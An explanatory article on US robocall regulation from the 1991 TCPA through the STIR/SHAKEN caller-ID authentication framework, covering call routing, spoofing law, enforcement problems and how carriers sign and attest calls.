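# Robocall regulation in the United States and how it changed the way carriers authenticate calls

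## How a phone call travels and why its caller ID could be faked

A robocall is a phone call placed by an autodialer or one that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice. Only some robocalls are illegal. The United States has regulated them since 1991, at first mainly through rules for the people who place them. Since 2019, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, have also imposed rules on carriers, the companies that originate, carry or deliver calls. Carriers must now sign caller ID information cryptographically on the modern parts of their networks, under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. They must also refuse calls from carriers that have not registered their anti-robocall measures with the FCC.

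Americans received about 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, according to figures from the call-protection company YouMail reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026). YouMail extrapolates the total from calls to its own users and includes calls that people want. It classed 49% of the total as telemarketing or suspected scams. People reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). True losses are higher because many victims never report, as an FTC official pointed out in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

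### The path of a call

When a clinic phones a patient with an appointment reminder, its phone system sends its carrier a request to connect a call to the patient's number. The clinic's carrier is called the originating carrier because it puts the call on the public phone network. If it has a direct link to the patient's carrier, called the terminating carrier, it hands the call over directly. Often it has no such link, so it passes the call to an intermediate carrier, which may pass it to another, until the call reaches the terminating carrier, which rings the patient's phone.

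A call's route depends largely on price. Under a practice called least-cost routing, a carrier sends each call to whichever intermediate carrier charges the least, so two reminders from the same clinic on the same morning may pass through different companies. Each carrier knows its upstream carrier, the one that handed it the call, because the two have a contract and settle bills, but it may know nothing about the companies further back. The terminating carrier, whose customer is the one likely to complain, may never have dealt with the company that let the caller onto the network.

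A company may originate one call and relay the next. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a set of proposed rules released in May 2026, the FCC said it intends its definitions to apply call by call for this reason.

Many firms, called resellers, sell phone service without owning a network, buying it wholesale from a carrier that does. The FCC treats the wholesaler as the originating carrier because its equipment places the call on the network, but the caller is the reseller's customer, so the originating carrier may not know who is calling. It can also be hard to tell which firms are carriers. Numeracle, a company that works on caller identity, gave the FCC the example of a firm that sells management software to medical offices and adds a feature that schedules automated reminder calls. The firm probably thinks of itself as a software company, but Numeracle argued that it was unclear whether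 the rules made it an originating carrier.

A foreign carrier originates a call from abroad, and other foreign carriers may relay it. A company in the United States, called the gateway carrier, then receives the call and sends it on to another American carrier. The gateway carrier matters to regulators because it is the first carrier on the path that American rules bind directly.

Sources disagree about where most illegal calls originate. Opening a June 2025 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* (2025), Representative Gary Palmer said that most illegal robocalls and robotexts originate overseas. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC that most illegal calls originate inside the United States, because the people behind them set up American phone companies for the purpose. Once somebody answers, a second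 internet call connects the victim to a scammer in a call centre abroad. Both statements can be true if Palmer meant where the criminals are and the groups meant where the call enters the network. The rules depend on where the call enters the network, and a call that starts at a shell company in the United States never passes through a gateway carrier.

### IP and non-IP networks

Carriers set up calls by two broad methods, and a single call may meet both on its way.

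Older, non-IP networks mostly use time-division multiplexing, which gives each conversation its own recurring time slot on a shared line. A separate signalling system, usually Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), carries the caller's number and the instructions for setting up and ending the call. IP networks send speech as packets of data, as the internet does, and set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). A SIP call begins with an INVITE message, which contains the number to ring and the number to show as the caller's. When two carriers use different systems, equipment between them converts calls from one to the other.

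Translating a call's signaling for a non-IP network loses information. An INVITE has headers in which a carrier can place extra data, and STIR/SHAKEN puts its digital signature in one of them. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier set of proposals, explains that the signature is lost when the call crosses a non-IP stretch. A single non-IP link in the middle is enough to remove it, even if the carriers at both ends have IP networks.

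The weakness of caller ID is older than this mismatch. Neither SS7 nor SIP has a built-in way to check that the calling number belongs to the caller. Altwlkany and colleagues attribute this to the designers' assumption that only trusted carriers would handle calls. That assumption was reasonable when SS7 became a standard in 1988. A phone company generally knew a line's number because it had installed the line, and the other companies on the path accepted the number it sent.

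Internet calling removed the grounds for carriers to trust the caller ID they received from one another, but the caller ID field stayed the same. A caller with suitable software could now enter the number to display, and the originating carrier could pass it on without checking it. The carriers that handled the call next could not tell a real number from an invented one, so they delivered what they received. Caller ID worked like the return address on an envelope, which the sender writes and the post office does not verify. The once small group of trusted companies had also grown, and by April 2026 the FCC's register held filings from 10,872 carriers.

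### Legal and illegal calls

Spoofing is sending a caller ID number other than that of the line making the call, and much of it is innocent. The FCC's example of permissible spoofing is a business that displays its main contact number in place of one it uses only for outbound calls. A clinic that does this for its reminder calls lets patients recognise the caller and ring back on a line that someone answers.

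The federal Truth in Caller ID Act makes spoofing illegal when the caller does it to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. A scammer who displays a bank's number and warns a customer of suspicious activity on an account plainly meets that test. According to the FTC (2026), some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and end with people moving their money to "protect" it. The harm need not be financial. Joshua Bercu, who runs the industry's group for tracing suspect calls, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee about a threatening call to a rural high school in West Virginia. Carriers traced the call within hours and helped the police establish that it did not originate locally.

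A clinic and a scammer posing as a bank look the same to the network when each sends a number other than that of the line in use. They differ in their purpose and their right to use the number, but the call carries no information about either. A ban on all spoofing would also have prohibited the clinic's calls.

Some robocalls are legal, such as those schools use to announce closures and those public bodies use for emergency messages. According to Altwlkany and colleagues, telemarketers may also use a prerecorded or artificial voice if they have the recipient's prior written consent and call between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. It is illegal to use robocalls to sell insurance to people who never agreed to hear from the seller, or to impersonate the tax authorities in order to steal.

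Robocalling and spoofing can occur together or separately, and either can be legal or illegal. The clinic's recorded reminder is a legal robocall with legal spoofing. A telemarketer may place illegal robocalls, without the recipients' consent, from a number it properly rents, and a scammer may spoof a bank's number on a live call. A perfect check on caller ID would therefore expose the false bank number but do nothing, on its own, about the telemarketer. It also would not detect a faked voice, which can come from a genuine number. Altwlkany and colleagues distinguish caller ID spoofing from voice spoofing, in which a fraudster uses AI to imitate someone the victim trusts.

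### Who profits and who pays

Internet calling brought the price of a call down to a fraction of a cent, and unanswered calls typically cost nothing. A robocaller now needs only software and an account with a company that connects calls, instead of a room full of phone lines. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work at the cloud communications company Infobip, write that coding assistants now let people with no programming skill use such services.

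Low calling prices let fraudsters profit from response rates that would ruin an honest business. If each call costs a tenth of a cent, for example, a million calls cost $1,000. The median loss in the FTC's reports of phone fraud for 2025 was $1,835, so one typical victim in a million calls would more than cover the phone bill. ConsumerAffairs reported that YouMail attributed 40 million or more calls in July 2026 to a single loan-offer campaign. At the same price, those calls would have cost about $40,000.

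The carriers that let these calls in also earn money from them. "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity," Numeracle told the FCC. Numeracle has a stake in this, since it wants a larger role for independent checks on callers. But the FCC has come to a similar view, that the desire for revenue deters at least some carriers from doing even basic checks on the companies whose traffic they accept. It also conceded that carriers may lose income if its proposals reduce the number of calls.

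Carriers have a reason to want fewer bad calls. People who distrust their phones stop answering them, and the FCC expects restored trust to bring legitimate traffic back over time. But some carriers have a stronger incentive than others. A large mobile company delivers calls to millions of subscribers, hears their complaints and can lose them to a rival. A small wholesale carrier that relays other companies' traffic may have no subscribers to lose. It collects its fee immediately, but would share any gain from a more trustworthy phone system with thousands of competitors. Left to themselves, the companies best placed to refuse bad calls often have the least to gain from doing so.

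Robocalls harm the people who receive them, but carriers decide whether to carry the calls. According to FTC data reported by ABC15, people aged 80 and over reported losing more money to scams that began with a phone call than to scams that began any other way, while every younger group reported losing the most to scams that began on social media. People who lose no money still lose time, and they miss important calls because they have stopped answering unknown numbers. The FCC estimated that wasted time, nuisance and fraud together cost $13.5 billion in 2020, though that estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a minute of annoyance.

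### Who can act against a bad call

The FCC regulates both the calls and the companies that carry them, so it can pursue both a robocaller and the carrier that let the robocaller onto its network. The FTC polices telemarketing and fraud, and it runs the National Do Not Call Registry, where people list numbers that telemarketers should not call. Altwlkany and colleagues report that the registry held 258 million active numbers in 2025 and received more than 2.6 million complaints that year. The FTC has less power over phone companies than the FCC does because the FTC's founding statute exempts common carriers, the legal category that includes traditional phone companies.

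Prosecutors handle criminal cases. Palmer told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the Justice Department had charged 25 people over calls in which the caller posed as a grandchild who needed bail money, a scheme that took more than $21 million from victims in over 40 states. State attorneys general also bring their own cases and press the federal government to do more. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reported that a 50-state coalition of attorneys general urged the FCC to strengthen its rules in July 2026.

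Private citizens who receive unlawful calls can also sue the callers under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which requires consent for most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The value of these suits is disputed. Stephen Waguespack of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, told the same House hearing that they punish legitimate companies and do not deter fraudsters, and Palmer agreed. The suits seldom reach criminals because lawyers have reason to prefer suing a known company, which has an address and assets, over a scammer behind a false number, who may have neither. But they can still deter a retailer tempted to call people without their consent. Companies whose names scammers use have also sued, and the hotel group Marriott won a trademark case against robocallers.

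Robocallers are hard to trace and prosecute because the displayed number may belong to someone uninvolved, and the person who chose it may live outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Carriers are easier to locate, and there are far fewer of them. In arguing for stricter duties on carriers, the FCC compared the 10,872 carriers in its register with the country's 471 million retail phone connections.

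## 1991 to 2012: rules that bound the caller but not the carrier

By 1991 more than 300,000 telemarketers were calling over 18 million Americans every day, according to the findings in the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (TCPA). Over half the states had already restricted such calls, but telemarketers could avoid a state's law by calling from another state, so Congress passed a federal one. Congress also considered whether call-screening technology could protect people, but concluded that the available devices cost too much and burdened the people they were meant to help, and that only a ban on automated calls without consent would work.

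### What the TCPA prohibits

The TCPA is stricter about mobile phones than about home lines. Nobody may call a mobile phone using an autodialer or an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the "prior express consent" of the person called. The same rule covers emergency lines and patients' rooms in hospitals. On home lines, the law restricts only artificial or prerecorded voices, so a company may autodial a house if a live person does the talking. Emergency calls are exempt from both rules. The stricter treatment of mobile phones made sense in 1991, when their owners commonly paid for the calls they received.

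The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Telemarketers of the time used machines that dialed numbers in order and could tie up a hospital's lines one after another. Congress therefore required equipment that plays recorded messages to free the line within five seconds of receiving a signal that the person has hung up. The message must begin by identifying the caller and must give a phone number or address.

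Congress let the FCC exempt recorded calls to home lines if they have no commercial purpose, or if they are commercial but contain no advertising and do not invade privacy. A political campaign can therefore play a recording to a landline without consent, but it needs consent to play the same recording to a mobile phone. Since 2019, Congress has required the FCC to limit the number of exempted calls. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Congress had also exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government, but the Supreme Court struck down that exemption in 2020 because it favoured one kind of speech over others.

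Anyone who receives an unlawful robocall can sue the caller for $500 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly, the judge may raise the award to as much as $1,500. State attorneys general can seek the same sums for their residents. These amounts apply to each call, so a retailer that plays 100,000 unlawful recordings risks $50 million in damages, or $150 million if it broke the law wilfully or knowingly. This gives retailers a strong reason to keep good records of consent.

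### The Do Not Call Registry and the ban on recorded sales calls

In 1994, Congress told the FTC to write its own rules for telemarketers. The resulting Telemarketing Sales Rule covers sales calls by live people as well as recordings. The TCPA had allowed the FCC to set up a national list of people who did not want sales calls, but the FCC instead required each company to keep its own list, so people had to ask each telemarketer separately to stop calling.

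In 2003 the FTC amended its rule to create the National Do Not Call Registry. A person lists a number once, and telemarketers must check the registry before they call. Two federal judges blocked the registry that September. Congress responded to the first ruling by passing a bill in a single day, and an appeals court overturned the second the following February. The FCC adopted matching rules, which cover industries outside the FTC's authority, such as banks and phone companies. If a company violates the FCC's do-not-call rules by calling a person more than once in a year, that person can sue for up to $500 a call, but the company has a defence if it took reasonable care to prevent such calls.

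The registry did much of what its designers intended. The FTC's 2013 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams*, cites a 2007 survey of people who had registered, in which 18% said they no longer received any telemarketing calls and another 59% said they received far fewer than before. The survey relied on people's impressions rather than counts of calls. More than 28,000 telemarketers consulted the registry in the 2012 fiscal year.

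The National Do Not Call Registry is a list for telemarketers to consult. It does not block calls, so a telemarketer who ignores it can still reach every number on it. Its rules also exempt charities, political campaigns and companies that already do business with the person called.

The FTC next banned prerecorded sales calls unless the recipient had agreed to them in writing. The ban took effect on September 1, 2009, with penalties of up to $16,000 a call. The FTC had already sued some robocallers under a rule against abandoned calls, which required telemarketers to connect a live salesperson within two seconds of the recipient's greeting. Campaigns that used only recordings always broke that rule. The new ban applied whether or not the recipient's number was on the registry. It also ended an exception for companies with an "established business relationship" with the recipient, which the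 FCC's rules still allowed, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *FTC Bans Prerecorded Messages in Telemarketing Calls*. The FCC dropped the exception in 2012.

The ban did not cover recordings that sold nothing, so an airline could still announce a cancelled flight. The FTC also listed calls from politicians, banks, phone companies and most charities as exempt. A telemarketing industry representative told The Washington Times (2009) that the ban was good for the business because people found the recordings annoying. He added that one more law "won't stop lawbreakers from breaking laws", so the ban would do nothing about the sellers of phony time-shares and prizes, who he said made most of the robocalls.

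### The Truth in Caller ID Act

Neither agency's consent rules dealt directly with false numbers. Congress did so in the Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010 and is now part of the U.S. Code section titled *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. To violate it, a person must act knowingly and with one of the wrongful purposes described earlier. The FCC can fine an offender up to $10,000 for each violation, or $30,000 for each day of a continuing violation, up to $1 million for a single act. A court can impose a criminal fine at the same rates. The Act exempts authorised police work and does not stop people from withholding their numbers.

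The intent test protects callers such as the clinic, but it also gives less harmful offenders a possible defense. A telemarketer who displays a false local number so that more people pick up can argue that he meant no fraud or harm. The Act targets whoever causes the false number to appear, so a carrier that passes the number along in good faith does not violate it.

### Changes to the consent rules since 2021

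Courts and the FCC have continued to revise what callers must do to obtain and keep consent. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but received texts about attempts to log in to one. Facebook's system sent them automatically to stored numbers, and the Court ruled unanimously that the system was not an autodialer because it did not use a random or sequential number generator. Most companies also call from lists of customers, so their equipment now falls outside the definition. The TCPA restrains them mainly through its rule on artificial and prerecorded voices, which the FCC confirmed in 2024 includes AI-generated ones. The FCC also tried to tighten the meaning of consent. Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Rule Imposes New 'One-to-One' Consent Requirements for Robocalls, Robotexts* reported the adoption of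 a rule that would have made people consent to one seller at a time. Comparison-shopping websites could no longer have treated a single ticked box as consent to calls from many companies. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect, ruling that the FCC could not add conditions to the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent".

People can also withdraw consent, and from 2015 the FCC let them do so in any reasonable way. In 2024 it decided that one opt-out should end all robocalls from that caller that require consent, even on unrelated matters. Banks and electric utilities objected to the cost of linking their separate systems, and in January 2026 the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) postponed this part of the rule to January 31, 2027. Before that date, the FCC replaced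 it with an order released on October 1, 2026 and in effect from November 25. A caller may now treat an opt-out from an informational call as covering only that category of call, so a patient who stops a clinic's billing messages can still get appointment reminders. An opt-out from a marketing call still ends all marketing calls from that company. A caller may also require people to use one opt-out method, provided it says so clearly and chooses from three: a keypress or spoken command during the call, a reply such as "stop" to a text, or a website or phone number. The law firm Wiley sets out these terms in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). In a September draft of the order, the FCC reasoned that people who opted out of payment reminders might lose fraud alerts without realising it. Consumer groups agreed with banks that the 2024 rule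 needed changing, though some wanted callers to offer a way to stop everything at once. The FCC has asked for comments on whether to require this.

### Why illegal calls grew

Complaints rose quickly after the 2009 ban. The FTC received about 63,000 complaints a month about illegal robocalls in the last quarter of 2009 and about 200,000 a month three years later. It received more than 3.4 million in 2016 and, according to the FTC (2017), passed that number in the first eight months of 2017. Complaints are an imperfect measure of calls, since they also depend on how many people know where to complain, and the FTC only began to count robocall complaints separately in late 2009. Still, a threefold rise in three years is hard to explain by better reporting alone, and it came when internet calling had made it cheap to place millions of calls.

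The companies that obeyed the rules were mostly ones the government could find. Some of the FTC's early robocall cases were against Dish Network, DIRECTV and the clothing retailer Talbots. In June 2013 the FTC announced a $7.5 million settlement with Mortgage Investors Corporation, a large refinancer of veterans' home loans. It was the biggest Do Not Call penalty the agency had collected. By then fraudsters had become a larger part of the problem. In one common recording, "Rachel" from "Cardholder Services" offered to lower the listener's credit card interest rate. Since late 2008 the FTC had required sales recordings to include an automated way to opt out, and scammers included one too. Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired a 2013 Senate hearing on robocalls, warned that pressing the scammers' opt-out button only confirmed that the number was in use and probably brought more calls.

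Fraudsters were also much harder to punish. The defendants in *FTC v. Navestad* made more than eight million robocalls with fake caller IDs while changing their names and moving their operations between countries. The FTC traced them, and a court ordered them to pay $30 million in penalties and give up $1.1 million in profits, but by July 2013 both were in hiding overseas. As first enacted, the TCPA's ban covered only callers "within the United States". Congress extended it to callers abroad in 2003, and did the same for the Truth in Caller ID Act in 2018. These amendments gave American courts authority over more people but did not make those people easier to find or collect money from.

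Other defendants had little money left by the time the FTC caught them. The FTC accused Asia Pacific Telecom of placing billions of recorded calls for dishonest telemarketers, using caller ID names such as "SALES DEPT" and numbers registered to companies with offices in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the Northern Mariana Islands. The settlement included a $5.3 million judgment, which the court suspended because the defendants could not pay it after surrendering assets worth about $3 million.

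At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams* (2013), McCaskill said the FTC had won more than $250 million in robocall cases and had collected $15 million, or about 6%. The FTC still shut down operations that had placed billions of calls, and prosecutors sent some of the people behind them to prison, including Kara Singleton Adams, who received more than 17 years for a scheme that sold worthless credit card services. Adams was in the United States, where prosecutors could reach her, but a robocaller overseas could reasonably expect to avoid both payment and prison.

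The FCC was in an even weaker position because, for most TCPA violations, it had to warn the offender and then catch the offender again before it could propose a fine. It also had only one year to act. Congress removed the warning requirement in 2019 and allowed four years for intentional violations. The FCC still cannot sue to collect unpaid fines and must refer them to the Justice Department. The department often cannot find the people who were fined or has more urgent cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). It actively pursued collection in two of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. One of the nine involved a network of companies, some foreign, that the FCC had fined nearly $300 million for car-warranty calls.

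Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. The Congressional Research Service writes that the department "recovered" $9.9 million in 2024 from an Idaho resident over thousands of spoofed robocalls, but the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, states that neither body collected any robocall penalties that year. The department had probably won a judgment for that amount but not yet received the money.

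### Carriers and the duty to complete calls

The TCPA required almost nothing of the carriers that delivered these calls. If the FCC created a national do-not-call list, carriers would have to tell their subscribers about it and inform telemarketers who bought phone service of the rules. Congress did not require carriers to check who their customers were, whether a caller had consent or whether the displayed number was real.

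The law also discouraged carriers from blocking robocalls on their own initiative. Under the Communications Act of 1934, traditional phone companies are common carriers, which must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. The FCC had long understood this to mean that they should complete calls. In 2007, when some long-distance companies refused to connect calls to rural numbers that were expensive to reach, FCC staff ruled that carriers could not block or restrict traffic, even to avoid charges they thought unfair.

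This duty made sense because a phone is useful for reaching any other phone, and a company free to choose which calls to connect could use that freedom against its rivals. But it also made blocking a call riskier for carriers than delivering it. A carrier that blocked a legitimate call by mistake might have broken the law, while one that delivered a scam call had generally complied with the law and earned its fee. The FCC didn't give carriers clearer permission to block calls until later years.

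The FTC had meanwhile begun to target companies that many robocallers depended on, which it called "chokepoints". It sued suppliers of bulk-calling software, as well as payment processors that took money from victims' bank accounts, because one such case could disrupt many scams at once. Phone companies were an obvious chokepoint too, but the exemption for common carriers kept the FTC from pursuing many of them.

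### The Robocall Challenge

At an October 2012 meeting of engineers, academics, industry representatives and law enforcement officials, the FTC launched a public contest with a $50,000 prize for technology that would block illegal robocalls. It received nearly 800 eligible entries and announced three winners in April 2013. The agency was still pursuing lawsuits, and had set up its own bank of phone numbers to receive robocalls and record them as evidence. But Lois Greisman, who led its telemarketing work, told senators that law enforcement alone was not enough.

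One of the winners was Nomorobo, designed by the freelance software developer Aaron Foss. It used simultaneous ringing, which rings a second line whenever a call arrives at the first. Software on the second line would examine the call and, if it recognised a robocall, answer and hang up before the customer had to deal with it. McCaskill compared it to a spam filter for email. The technology that Congress had judged inadequate in 1991 had become much cheaper, and a filter could stop a call without anyone having to identify the caller, sue and collect. The design worked only for customers whose carrier offered simultaneous ringing. Primus, a Canadian carrier, already gave its customers a free screening service.

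Foss (2013), in *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams*, told senators that the technology to block illegal robocalls already existed, but named caller ID spoofing as one difficulty. A filter that relies on the displayed number can block a known scammer only until the scammer displays a different number. If the new number belongs to someone else, the filter may also block the owner's calls.

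## 2013 to 2018: how engineers designed a signature for phone calls

Filters like Foss's could work reliably only if scammers could no longer display any number they liked. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had already tried to secure caller ID on SIP calls with RFC 4474. This standard let the caller's network sign parts of a call request, but apparently nobody used it. Peterson, Jennings and colleagues (2018), in *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)*, blamed two main faults. The standard handled phone numbers badly, and its signatures covered details that companies along the route commonly changed, so a legitimate call could arrive with an invalid signature.

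In 2013 the IETF set up a working group called Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) to try again, and in February 2018 it published the group's three core standards. RFC 8225 defines the Personal Assertion Token, or PASSporT, a short signed record of a call. RFC 8224, by Peterson and colleagues, specifies how networks attach the token to a SIP call and check it. RFC 8226 defines the certificates that identify the signer. The new signature covers essentially the two phone numbers and the time, which is less than the old one covered. Peterson and colleagues accepted that a determined attacker might exploit the unsigned details, because they mainly wanted to stop people from simply claiming someone else's number.

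STIR left open who should sign a call and how much the signer had to know about the caller. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), which writes standards for phone companies, worked on these questions with the SIP Forum, an association that promotes SIP. Their joint task force put a draft, *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (SIP Forum, 2016), to a ballot in October 2016, and the standard followed in January 2017. Under SHAKEN, carriers sign calls and must grade what they know about each caller. *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) then added SHAKEN's extra fields to the IETF's token format. A draft replacement circulated by the IETF in July 2026 keeps the same fields (IETF, 2026).

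### How carriers sign and check a call

A carrier that signs calls keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The private key is a very large number, *d*. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve, which the carrier's software finds by adding a fixed starting point to itself *d* times. A computer can calculate the public key from *d* almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to calculate *d* from the public key. The carrier can therefore produce signatures that anyone can check and nobody else can forge.

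Suppose the clinic places a reminder call at 10 a.m. Eastern time on March 3, 2026. It calls a patient at 202-555-0178 and displays its main number, 202-555-0143. The clinic's carrier first identifies its customer, perhaps from an account login or from the physical line that the call arrived on. It then checks whether the clinic may use the displayed number. The carrier assigned that number to the clinic itself, so it chooses the highest attestation level, A. Its software then writes a token with five fields:

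| Field | Value in this call | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| attest | A | What the carrier knows about the caller and the number |
| dest | 12025550178 | The number that the clinic called |
| iat | 1772550000 | When the carrier issued the token, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| orig | 12025550143 | The number that the clinic displays |
| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | A code for the source of the call, which only the signing carrier can interpret |

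A short header in front of these fields identifies the token as a SHAKEN token, names the signing method and gives the web address of the carrier's certificate. The software strips spaces and hyphens from the phone numbers and puts the fields in alphabetical order, because the signature depends on every character and the same facts in a different order would produce a different signature.

The software runs the header and the fields through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. If one digit of the clinic's phone number changes, the hash is completely different. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. It then puts the signed token in the Identity header of the call's INVITE message. Any intermediate carriers should pass that header on unchanged.

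When the INVITE arrives, the patient's carrier reads the caller's number from the message, because the patient will see that number, and checks it against the token. It downloads the certificate of the clinic's carrier, unless it has a recent copy, and confirms that an approved company issued the certificate and that nobody has revoked it. It also checks that the token is fresh. Peterson and colleagues recommend a limit of 60 seconds. Then it uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature. The test fails if anyone has altered the token or signed it with a different private key.

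Peterson and colleagues left each carrier to decide what to do with the result of checking a call's signature. Under SHAKEN, the carrier passes it to call-screening software, which another company may supply. The software can combine it with other evidence, such as complaints about the number, and then let the phone ring, label the call as suspected spam or block it.

The token includes the time and the destination to stop scammers from reusing it. Suppose a bank calls a scammer, who copies the bank's valid token and attaches it to another call that displays the bank's number. The token gives the scammer's number as the destination, so it does not match a call to anyone else, and it expires after a minute. Carriers can also store recent tokens and detect when one appears twice. However, a carrier cannot treat every mismatched destination as fraud, because a forwarded call legitimately reaches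 a phone other than the one the caller dialled.

STIR/SHAKEN signs information about a call, which lets people detect changes to it, but does not encrypt any of it. Encryption would hide the information from anyone without the right key. The token is in base64, an encoding that any computer can reverse without a key, so every company that handles the call can read it. The FCC's May 2026 proposals wrongly say that the originating carrier encrypts information about the call and the terminating carrier decrypts it with a public key.

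This exposes little to the carriers on the route, which need the phone numbers to connect the call anyway. But a leaked signed record is more convincing than a leaked ordinary one. Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* that the signer cannot plausibly deny it later. A leaked token from the clinic's call would be good evidence that someone at the patient's number had dealings with the clinic.

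### What A, B and C mean

The SHAKEN standard defines three attestation levels, which ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* quotes and explains. For an A, or full attestation, the signing carrier must meet three conditions: it is responsible for putting the call on the IP network; it has a "direct authenticated relationship with the customer" and can identify that customer; and it has established "a verified association" between the customer and the displayed number. For a B, or partial attestation, the carrier meets the first two conditions but has not verified the number. A C, or gateway attestation, means the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call.

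If the clinic's call arrives with a valid signature and an A, the patient's carrier can conclude that the clinic's carrier knows its customer and accepts that the customer may display 202-555-0143. The number is probably genuine if the signing carrier is honest and careful.

The same clinic could get a B without doing anything wrong if it rented its number from one carrier and placed its reminder calls through a cheaper one. The cheaper carrier would know the clinic but might have no record of its right to the number. The SIP Forum's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities* (2020) examines cases like this. One remedy is for the carrier that assigned the number to issue the clinic a delegate certificate listing the numbers the clinic may use. Without such proof, the patient's carrier learns from a B that the signing carrier can identify the caller, but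 the displayed number could still belong to someone else.

If the clinic hires a call centre abroad to make its reminder calls, the American gateway carrier receives each call from a foreign carrier, knows nothing about the clinic and signs with a C. The patient's carrier learns which company brought the call into the country, but not who is calling or whether the number is real. A carrier should also use a C for a call from its own customer if it has not properly established who that customer is.

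These definitions leave a lot to the carrier's judgement, especially what counts as verifying a number. According to ATIS, a carrier might keep a list of each customer's numbers and reject any call that displays a different one. That would stop a customer from displaying a bank's number. The carrier might instead only record that the customer agreed to its terms of use, and rely on the customer to follow them. Either method could lead to an A, and the patient's carrier could not tell which one was used.

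An A is even weaker when a reseller sits between the signing carrier and the caller, because the carrier may be relying on the reseller's assurance that it knows the caller. The definitions use "customer" for whoever deals directly with the carrier, which in this case is the reseller. ATIS advises that if the carrier assigned the number to the reseller, the carrier may give the call an A without checking who is calling. If the number belongs to the reseller's own customer, the reseller should assure the carrier that it can trace that customer and that only that customer will use the number.

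The token's origid field holds a code that can help trace a call within the signing carrier's network. Carriers may assign a code to a particular customer, a group of customers or a piece of equipment. ATIS suggested that the codes could also help screening software judge the reputation of a source, which would require carriers to reuse a code across many calls. Wendt and Barnes instead recommended a new code for every call, so that only the signing carrier could tell which calls shared a source. Otherwise, outsiders could work out which callers used the same service and perhaps where they were. With a new code each time, a carrier can still trace its own calls, but screening software can't use the code to recognise a bad source.

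### Who may sign calls

Signatures would be of little use if anyone could get a certificate. STIR allows certificates that list phone numbers. In an example from Peterson and colleagues, the signer's certificate covers a block of 1,000 numbers, and the receiving carrier checks that the block includes the caller's number. ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2026), the current standard for SHAKEN certificates, instead limits an ordinary carrier's certificate to a code that identifies the carrier. SHAKEN did not adopt STIR's option of listing numbers in carriers' certificates, which is the option Adei and colleagues describe when they write that the certificates tie carriers to specific numbers or ranges.

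SHAKEN needs attestation levels because its certificates identify carriers by code rather than listing phone numbers. If certificates listed numbers, a carrier could not validly sign for a number outside its list. Under SHAKEN, an approved carrier can validly sign a call from any number, so the receiving carrier has to rely on the attestation level to judge whether the caller has a right to use that number. The practical advantage of carrier codes is that a certificate stays correct when customers take their numbers to another company.

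The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) decides which carriers may obtain certificates. The phone industry set it up in 2018, following a plan from an FCC advisory group, and its board members come from different parts of the industry. A company called iconectiv, the Policy Administrator, applies the STI-GA's rules and vets the carriers. It also approves the certification authorities, the companies that issue certificates. The FCC counted 11 such companies in April 2026.

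Under a May 2021 policy, reproduced in the STI-GA's *STIGA Board Policy Decision Binder* (2026), a carrier generally must have a current Form 499-A (a revenue report) on file with the FCC and an operating company number (a code that identifies it within the industry) to qualify. It must also have certified to the FCC that it either signs calls or follows the FCC's rules on preventing robocalls. None of these requirements involves examining the carrier's calls.

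Once iconectiv approves a carrier, it issues a service provider code token, which the carrier uses to obtain certificates and never attaches to a call. The carrier generates a pair of keys, stores the private key securely, and sends the public key and the token to a certification authority. The authority checks iconectiv's signature on the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the carrier's code. The carrier posts the certificate on a public web server, where other carriers can download it. Websites get their certificates in a similar way, but a website's owner can prove control of a domain name by automated means such as e-mail. Carriers had no equivalent, so SHAKEN's designers added the token.

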